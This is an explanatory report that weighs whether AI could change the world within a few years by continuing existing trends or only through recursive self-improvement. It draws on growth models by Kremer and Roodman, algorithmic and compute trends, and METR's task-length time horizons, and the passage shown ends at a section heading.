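# Whether AI could transform the world within a few years on existing trends, or only through recursive self-improvement

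## The question, and how large a change it describes

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic began to sell systems that write text and computer code on request. These systems learn from large amounts of data. Developers make each generation more capable by training it with more computing power and finding better ways to use it. Researchers score the systems on standard tests, so anyone can plot the scores and extend the trend. Some forecasters expect AI to change the world within a few years by as much as the world has changed since about 1500.

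People who forecast this change disagree about why it would happen. Some think existing trends will produce it if they continue. Others think those trends fall well short, and that the change requires a process that is new or has barely begun, above all AI that speeds up the research that produces better AI, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A forecast based on a measured trend is about as reliable as the trend, while one based on a feedback effect needs evidence that the effect exists and is strong enough to produce the change.

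### The answers on offer

*Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the plainest version of the argument from existing trends. It expects explosive progress because this "follows if trends continue at anything like current rates", and gives about 60% odds that gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces) will grow by well over 10% a year, and perhaps by over 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also starts from a trend but predicts slower change. It extends the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can finish, and estimates a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It treats recursive self-improvement only as a reason why the date might be earlier. The post then adds a separate delay before AI actually does even half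 of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Adding the two middle estimates gives a date of about 2044 for AI doing half of those jobs.

Other forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research. The best known is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. In *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, Weinberg compared it with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that puts powerful AI much further off, and traced the gap between them to two assumptions. One is that AI systems able to program on their own can advance AI much faster through recursive self-improvement. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how AI that can take over AI research builds better AI, which soon afterwards can do all white-collar work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a similar path in mind.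 In an interview summarised in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he saw a reasonable chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year.

A less familiar answer emphasizes feedback loops outside the AI laboratory. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three loops that could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. Only self-improving algorithms might do this in months. The other two may take five to 20 years, and they do not need AI far beyond human ability. The obvious example is machines that build machines. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a hypothetical in which ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build enough robots to double their number each year. After ten years there are about ten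 million. If better materials and energy then cut the doubling time to six months, there are about ten trillion after another ten years. *AI 2027* includes both kinds of loop, one after the other. As Second Thoughts recounts in *When Decades Become Days*, vastly superhuman AI arrives in that scenario in late 2027, and a robot economy has filled its special economic zones by early 2030.

Finally, many people think that a change of this size will not come in a few years by any route, though they dispute different claims. Second Thoughts calls massive change in the next few years unrealistic but sees a strong case for world-altering AI within 50 years. Bill Gates expects a turbulent transition of about 20 years, according to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder*. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects faster progress than in nearly any other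 technology, but not runaway progress. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good grounds for the explosive growth that the boldest forecasts assume will follow.

### Five centuries as a measure

The most developed version of the comparison with the 1500s is a comment that Kokotajlo posted in February 2026 and that Twyman reprinted in *The Approach of the 2030s*. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine an ordinary person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that five centuries feel like five years. In the first year Henry VIII breaks with Rome and the Armada sails, but at the end of it people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. Newton publishes in the second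 year and Watt improves the steam engine in the third, and daily life still looks much the same. Railways, the telegraph, Darwin, electric light and aircraft all come in the fourth year, and the fifth runs from the Depression to chatbots.

Kokotajlo derives the five years in this story from an assumption, not from any measured series. He supposes a future with trillions of superhuman AIs that think at least a hundred times faster than people, so 500 years of change would take five. He adds that the analogy may understate the change, since the AIs would also become more numerous, faster and smarter over time. The comparison therefore illustrates how large a change he has in mind, but is not evidence that one is coming.

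In this report, "transformation" means a change in how people live and produce as large as the change since 1500. This is a demanding measure, because that period includes the whole of the Industrial Revolution, the scientific revolution before it and the twentieth century after it. Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, sorts the expectations he hears into three sizes: something like the internet, something like the Industrial Revolution, and a rupture in history. (He uses 1500 differently, likening today's public to Europeans who had heard of the Americas but could not tell how big they were.) The summary of *AI 2027* that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts an impact over the next decade greater than that of the Industrial Revolution.

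World output, which is population times output per head, gives a rough measure of the change. Kokotajlo says the population grew from about 400 million to about 7 billion, or about 17 times. Nobody kept accounts of world output in 1500, so every figure for output per head at that date is a later reconstruction. If output per head has risen about elevenfold since then, total output has risen about two hundredfold. Two hundred is a round working value, so the table below also shows what happens if it is badly wrong.

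For output to rise by a factor of R in T years, it has to grow by an average of R^(1/T) − 1 a year. A 200-fold rise in five years requires growth of about 190% a year, since the fifth root of 200 is about 2.89. At that rate, output doubles about every eight months.

| Total rise (R) | Yearly growth needed over 5 years | Yearly growth needed over 10 years | Time needed at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
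| 50 times | 119% | 48% | 132 years |
| 100 times | 151% | 58% | 156 years |
| 200 times | 189% | 70% | 179 years |
| 400 times | 231% | 82% | 203 years |

An eightfold error in R changes the required growth rate from 119% to 231% a year, and every figure in that range is far outside experience. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even growth that economists would regard as a historic break would be too slow. At 10% a year, a two-hundredfold rise takes 56 years, and at 100% a year it takes nearly eight. The same post reports Christiano's prediction, from an earlier debate, that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, and the five years allowed for a two-hundredfold rise begin with that interval, output will only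 have doubled after four years, leaving a hundredfold rise for the fifth.

Output figures also leave out much of what people mean by a changed world. No amount of money could buy a telephone or a vaccine in 1500, so comparing output across five centuries means comparing largely different goods. GDP does not directly record that more children survive, or that sources of power have changed completely. Second Thoughts points out that people had little beyond muscle and some wind power until the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's narrator notices other changes, such as a lost faith, a move to the city and a job whose title did not exist a few months before. Conversely, robots that built robots could multiply output while households lived much as before, and the Astral Codex Ten post allows for GDP that soars after humans are gone. A two-hundredfold rise in output therefore gives the order of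 magnitude of a transformation, but is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for one.

### Three kinds of growth

Whether a trend could ever produce such numbers depends on its shape. Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. It is superexponential when the percentage rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme form of superexponential growth, in which the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. The three columns below all start at 1 and grow by 20% in the first year.

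| Year | Exponential (20% every year) | Superexponential (20%, then 5 points more each year) | Hyperbolic (6 divided by the years left until year 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 5.34 | infinite |

The columns are almost the same for the first two years, and no one could tell them apart using noisy data. By year five they differ by more than a factor of two. Much of the argument over AI forecasts is about which column a short series of data matches.

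Everyday talk of "accelerating" growth blurs the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth adds more each year, but its percentage rate never changes. Thorstad illustrates the difference with machine intelligence. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In the hyperbolic model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve that fits past growth must stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity. Thorstad's example is a well-known model from 1960 in which world population became infinite by 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

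### What "recursive self-improvement" can mean

People use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for claims of very different strength. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others focus on acceleration and don't require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the idea into parts.

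The weakest condition is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, as when chip designers use computers to design better chips. AI has had such loops for a long time. A stronger condition is R&D automatability, which means that AI working alone can make technical advances at least as good as those of human researchers, for the same cost. Even then, a company might keep its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI is sufficient to keep AI progress accelerating while all outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, is hyperbolic growth, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

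None of these follows automatically from the one before. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" result. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it may not. Progress could slow even in a laboratory with no humans if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work has to wait for scarce computing power. Evidence that AI helps with AI research, or even does all of it, therefore does not establish whether progress will speed up and keep speeding up.

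Here, RSI means AI that helps make better AI, which then helps more. How much of the work the AI does is specified each time. "Intelligence explosion" means a very rapid rise in capability driven by RSI, which is the looser sense most forecasters use, except where a writer means the strict one.

### Which trend?

How soon AI would transform the world "if the trend continues" depends on which trend is meant. Pueyo's *The Dawn of Magic* lists several with very different speeds. Farming populations doubled about every thousand years and the industrial economy about every 20. Under Moore's law computing doubled every two years, and the cost of a given task done with AI now halves every 100 days. A two-hundredfold change takes between seven and eight doublings, which is about 150 years at the industrial pace, about 15 at the pace of Moore's law, and a little over two at the pace of AI costs. All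 three figures are extrapolations of real series. But a two-hundredfold fall in the cost of an AI task is very different from a two-hundredfold rise in world output, and anyone who infers the second from the first is assuming the hardest part of the forecast.

Trends in a single quantity can also point to different futures, depending on where it is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the length of task that AI completes on benchmarks with the length it completes in real research work at OpenAI. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length in real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the benchmark trend would suggest.

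Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* says that automated researchers would need only to accelerate "existing trendlines" in algorithmic progress, which then ran at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. In the essay's scenario, they achieve five or more orders of magnitude in one year, a factor of at least 100,000, which would take at least ten years at the old rate. A reader could call this faster progress along the same trend or a break from the trend, and whether the forecast counts as an extrapolation depends on that choice. A forecaster who appeals to a trend therefore has to say which quantity it tracks, and whether its growth rate will stay the same or keep rising as it has in the past.

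## What the history of economic growth predicts

World output is the closest available measure of a transformation, but extrapolating it gives opposite answers depending on how far back the data go. Output grew more than tenfold between 1950 and 2020, or 3% to 4% a year. At that rate, a two-hundredfold increase would take 135 to 180 years. Over the past ten thousand years, however, the growth rate itself has risen enormously, and a curve fitted to that longer record reaches infinity around the middle of this century.

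Growth may even fall below its postwar pace. Roodman (2020), working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the usual reasoning in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Population growth is fading, and poorer countries can grow quickly only until they catch up with richer ones, so world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, a two-hundredfold rise would take about 215 years. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) go further. They found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, tends to rise by a constant amount, not a constant percentage. An index that starts at 100 and gains two points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% fifty years later. The trend since 1950 therefore cannot produce a transformation soon unless something is added to it.

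### More people, more ideas

Over the long run, however, growth has sped up. According to estimates assembled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), world population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and 0.073% a year from then until 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year.

Kremer explained the rise with a simple model. Output Y depends on technology A and on a population p that works a fixed amount of land, so that Y = A × p^α. The exponent α is less than one because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus argued, so better technology eventually supports a larger population at the same income per head. If land accounts for a third of output (α = 2/3), doubling A eventually supports eight times as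 many people.

The model also needs an account of where technology comes from. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Everyone can then use the invention, since one farmer's use of an idea does not stop another from using it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives a single equation:

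growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the level, which makes growth hyperbolic. In Kremer's main estimate, each extra billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly population growth. At that rate, a population of one billion takes 95 years to double, then 48 years to double again, then 24. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many would take only 191 years. Starting from three billion people in 1960, the same formula gives an infinite population in about 2023. The 1960 model that Thorstad cites gives a similar date, Friday 13 November 2026, apparently chosen as a joke.

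Kremer ran a separate test on regions that lost contact with each other. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500, and the ranking matched. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang. The people of Flinders Island had died out. A random ordering of the five would match this one once in 120 tries. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also predicted far too few people for the Americas relative to the Old World.

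### Extending the long curve

Roodman applied the same idea to output. In his model, the growth rate of output, Y, equals s × Y^B, plus a constant for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is one, the growth rate is proportional to output, as it is to population in Kremer's equation. If B is anything above zero, growth is superexponential and, without shocks or depreciation, output reaches infinity on a finite date.

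The model's main technical advance is that it includes shocks. A plague or a war lowers output, and because growth depends on output, it also delays later growth. Roodman treated history as one of many paths it could have taken, and chose the parameter values that made the recorded path most likely. From data beginning in 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. He calculated that the median path from 2019's output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and that the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

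| Series that Roodman fitted | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC (his preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
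| World population from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

With B at 0.55, a smooth version of the curve produces a two-hundredfold rise in five years, but only in the five years that end three or four months before the curve reaches infinity, where the model is least believable. Roodman points out that real inventions take time to spread, that the economy draws on limited flows of energy and resources, and that people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to the model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run pattern is a sign of instability, which could mean an explosion, an implosion or some mixture.

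The curve shows a milder acceleration earlier on. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, reports that the model gives a 50% chance that yearly growth will reach 30% by 2043. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* uses a similar benchmark of 20 to 30% a year for the effect of transformative AI. Such growth would be roughly ten times today's rate, but output would still take 20 years to rise two-hundredfold at 30% and 29 years at 20%.

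The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to much the same history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential eras: hunting, farming and industry. In a later version of the paper (Hanson 2000), each era grows about a hundred times faster than the one before. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), Hanson put the current doubling time at 15 years. He thought the economy might move to a faster era within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. According to Roodman, by the 2000 version of the first paper Hanson expected output to double in a matter of days.

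A two-hundredfold rise would take about eight months at one end of Hanson's 1998 range and 30 years at the other. His window for the change ends in about 2048, almost exactly when Roodman's median path reaches infinity. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both used many of the same estimates of early population.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

For the 2020 population of nearly eight billion, Kremer's equation implies population growth of about 4% a year. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that growth actually peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. It fell because people became richer and had fewer children, not because of war or famine.

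Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model. At low incomes, extra income keeps more children alive, so population grows faster. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more, so they have smaller families. For most of history, population grew fast enough that better technology barely raised income per head. But technological progress kept speeding up, and people can only reproduce so fast, so income per head eventually began to rise. Once it had risen far enough, births fell. Output still rose, but it no longer made the number of inventors grow faster and faster.

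This can also explain why growth has been fairly constant since 1950. Kremer takes up a refinement by the economist Charles Jones, in which yearly additions to technology equal g × p × A^φ. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the search for more. If φ is less than one, a constant number of researchers produces a falling percentage growth rate, and technology can grow steadily only if the population does. Technology's long-run growth rate is then n/(1 − φ), where n is population growth. If φ is one half, for example, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2%. If the population stops growing, technological growth eventually falls to zero. If this account is right, we can't safely extrapolate the steady growth since 1950 either, because it depends on population growth, which is coming to an end.

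Roodman has some doubts about it. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per head has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. National figures are a poor test, however, since countries use one another's inventions. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because it invented much of it. A country can also put a larger share of its people into research, though not indefinitely.

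AI might restore the link between more output and more researchers. Rich societies do not turn extra output into extra children, but they could turn it into extra computers, and if AI can do a researcher's work, more computers mean more researchers. A reader's comment on the essay *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* similarly argues that AI systems can copy themselves, so human population growth would no longer be the main constraint. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why this fits the recent record. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs a growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. The same models produce superexponential growth once more output leads to more people, or to something that does their work.

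The restored loop could make growth hyperbolic again even if φ is far below zero, meaning that each idea makes the next one much harder to find. Suppose that N workers, human or artificial, produce output of A × N, where A is the level of technology, and that a fixed share s of this output buys more workers at a constant price. The number of workers then grows at a rate of s × A. If they improve technology according to Jones's equation, with N in place of p, the growth rate of technology approaches s × A / (2 − φ). This rate is proportional to A, so growth is hyperbolic.

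The algebra leaves out land, energy, worn-out equipment and any work that AI cannot do. Roodman's fuller model includes depreciation and a fixed supply of natural resources, and it tolerates severely diminishing returns too. American data suggest that when technology doubles, a given amount of research spending adds only about an eighth as much to it as before. In his example, this fraction would have to fall below about 1/500 before the economy could settle at a constant level of output. But he also assumes that output can buy more of every input except natural resources, and whether AI makes this true of labour is exactly what is in dispute. (The returns to research on AI software are a separate and narrower question.)

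An example from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* shows how reinvesting output in technology accelerates growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input from two to six and output to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would have gone from one to two to four, which is ordinary exponential growth. The standard growth theory that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s doesn't produce this acceleration because he assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

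### Disputes over the record

All of this rests on estimates for periods when almost nobody collected data. The margin of error that Roodman adopts for world population is 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. Estimates of income are even less reliable. The economic historian Angus Maddison has average income falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453 in 1990 dollars, and then rising to $566 by 1500. The method of DeLong (1998), which works backwards from the modern relationship between income and population growth, gives a rise from $404 to $494 by 1000 and almost no change by 1500. The two series therefore place most of the growth in different periods. For dates before 1500 that Maddison does not cover, Roodman assumed that income rose along with population, so part of his data comes from a model.

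Kremer gives good reasons to trust his result despite errors in the ancient population figures. The percentage errors are large, but nobody doubts that growth was tiny compared with modern rates. Random errors would also tend to hide the pattern he found. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, so a low population appears to go with high growth, the opposite of what his model predicts. Roodman's results are also robust when he raises or lowers the early figures, adjusting the earliest ones most. These checks support the broad finding that growth sped up over thousands of years, but they do much less to show whether it sped up smoothly.

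Ben Garfinkel disputes that growth has accelerated smoothly. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he tests whether growth rates have been proportional to the size of the economy and concludes that they have not. He argues that a few separate jumps fit the record as well as a smooth curve does. If he is right, the farming and industrial revolutions were distinct events with their own causes, and the record is no evidence that another is due. Roodman replied that strict proportionality is the wrong test, since any B above zero still leads to infinity and his own estimate is only 0.55. Roodman's reply answers the objection about proportionality but not the argument for separate jumps.

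Some of the best evidence for jumps comes from Roodman's own work. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and when he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th. Three such results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution broke with what came before. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds similar breaks in productivity, which rose in a straight line that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to steadily accelerating growth, which seems fair. The two sides' wording can also hide how much they agree. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that people can call the same ten thousand years continuous because they see one hyperbolic curve,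 or discontinuous because the Industrial Revolution arrived so suddenly.

The slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century is a more direct problem for extending the curve. World output grew by about 2.65% a year from 2015 to 2022, on World Bank figures, which is below the average since 1950. Growth per head in the richest countries has fallen too, so slower population growth does not fully explain the slowdown. If output were still on the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, it would have been growing by about 6% a year at its 2019 level. Roodman's median date for reaching infinity has also moved later, from 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 using data up to 2019.

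Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that a century is a short time on this scale, so the current slowdown may be only a pause. That is possible, but it is no reason to expect the pause to end soon. The demographic explanation is more useful because it predicts when growth would speed up. Growth should stay slower as long as extra output does not produce extra researchers, and should accelerate if AI changes that. On this view, the slowdown is not evidence against an AI-driven explosion, but ten thousand years of acceleration are not independent evidence for one either.

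Anyone who cites the long history of growth as a trend toward transformation is therefore relying on a feedback loop. Growth accelerated because output supported more people and more people had more ideas, and it stopped accelerating when that link failed. A forecaster who expects the acceleration to resume has to assume that AI will do what population growth used to do. Someone who prefers Hanson's eras or Garfinkel's jumps needs a reason to expect a new one now. Only the growth since 1950 can be projected forward without a new source of acceleration, and even at its full pace, it would take more than a century to produce a change as large as the one since 1500.

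## What AI trends reach if nothing speeds up

The quantities that AI researchers track grow far faster than any economic series. World output takes about 25 years to double, while the computing power used to train the largest AI models doubles in about five months. If any existing trend can transform the world without speeding up, it is probably one of these. They include measures of both what developers put into their models and what the models can do.

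### Inputs and scores

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year for nearly a decade, so each year developers need a third as much compute to reach the same capability. Matthew Adelstein, the blogger who put 60% odds on explosive growth in his Effective Altruism Forum essay, multiplies the two figures to get fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Using an estimate he attributes to Anthropic, he then multiplies by three for improvements developers make after the main training run, which brings the total to 45-fold a year.

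Estimates of efficiency growth start at threefold a year and rise as forecasters count more kinds of improvement. Including improvements made after training raises the figure to ninefold. On Adelstein's figures, the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen tenfold a year since 2022, but that applies to using models, not training them. Over five years, threefold annual growth multiplies efficiency by 243 and ninefold growth by about 59,000, so two people who both expect efficiency to "stay on trend" may expect very different futures.

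If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows two-hundredfold in just under two years. World output has grown by the same factor since 1500, but effective compute is an input, and much of its growth comes from companies spending more each year, which they cannot do indefinitely.

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

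| Series | Recent pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 5 times a year | about 5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | about 3 times a year, more on wider definitions | about 8 months or less |
| ECI | 14 to 15 points a year | none, since the scale has no natural zero |
| METR's 50% time horizon | about 8 to 10 times a year | 3.6 to 4 months |

ECI points are hard to interpret on their own. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling in the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. Both figures are close to the doubling times METR finds directly, but this is only weak confirmation because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

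### How METR builds a time horizon

Most benchmarks are of little use for measuring long trends, because AI systems soon answer nearly everything correctly and researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by rating tasks from different tests by how long they take a skilled person. A task that takes an hour counts as harder than one that takes a minute, whichever test it comes from.

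METR first times people doing the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, used 170 tasks from three collections. The easiest collection consists of 66 single steps in a software developer's work, each taking between one and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

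AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Human time turns out to be a good predictor of whether they succeed. When METR announced the paper in March 2025, the models of the day almost never failed on the shortest tasks. To summarise how success falls as tasks get longer, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

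A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, which would put the 90% horizon at about seven minutes and the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. A curve that fits the middle of the data may be badly wrong at the extremes, so the 99% figure is unreliable, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. Gary Marcus makes this his main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calling 50% a low bar and pointing out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%.

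If b stays the same from one model to the next, however, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as often. Requiring more reliability then delays each milestone but doesn't change the pace. METR's charts show roughly this pattern, although Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the speed-up after 2024 is less clear at 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Naam estimates that the difference can be as much as tenfold.

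### From two working days to a working year

Lee (2026) lists the horizons of successive models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in February 2026. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at at least 16 hours.

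A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold rise, or almost seven doublings. When AI could complete year-long tasks with a 50% success rate therefore depends mainly on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Period or source | Seven doublings take | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 1.7 years | late 2027 |
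| 4 months | readings from later in 2026 | 2.3 years | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | 3.8 years | late 2029 |

All three dates fall within a few years. If nothing speeds up or slows down, then by the end of 2029 at the latest, AI will have even odds of finishing a well-specified software project that would take a capable newcomer a year. An 80% success rate would come later, but not much later. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at three hours, a little over nine doublings short of a year-long project. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a year in the spring of 2029.

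Fox extrapolates from Opus 4.6's twelve-hour time horizon, assuming it doubles every seven months. He expects the horizon to reach a week in 2028, a month the year after and a full year in 2031. His dates fit the trend if a year means all 8,760 hours. If it means 2,000 working hours, the same trend reaches year-long tasks in mid-2030, so published dates for them can differ by more than a year even when forecasters agree about AI progress.

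The starting point is uncertain too. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the set of tasks as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and that the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At four months per doubling, the low end would put the work-year in November 2028 and the high end in December 2027. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider, from five to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

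On 20 November 2026, METR published results for newer models in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that trend continues from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours in about May 2028.

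The new figure also provides a check on the table. Starting from 16 hours in March, the horizon would have reached about 61 hours by September if it doubled every 89 days, 43 hours if it doubled every four months, and 29 hours if it doubled every 196 days. A working week fits the four-month trend best. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly used Anthropic's internal capabilities index to estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The check is rough because the March figure was only a lower bound and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

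Changing the tasks used to measure time horizons can change the trend as well as the individual estimates. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper.

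### Choosing a rate

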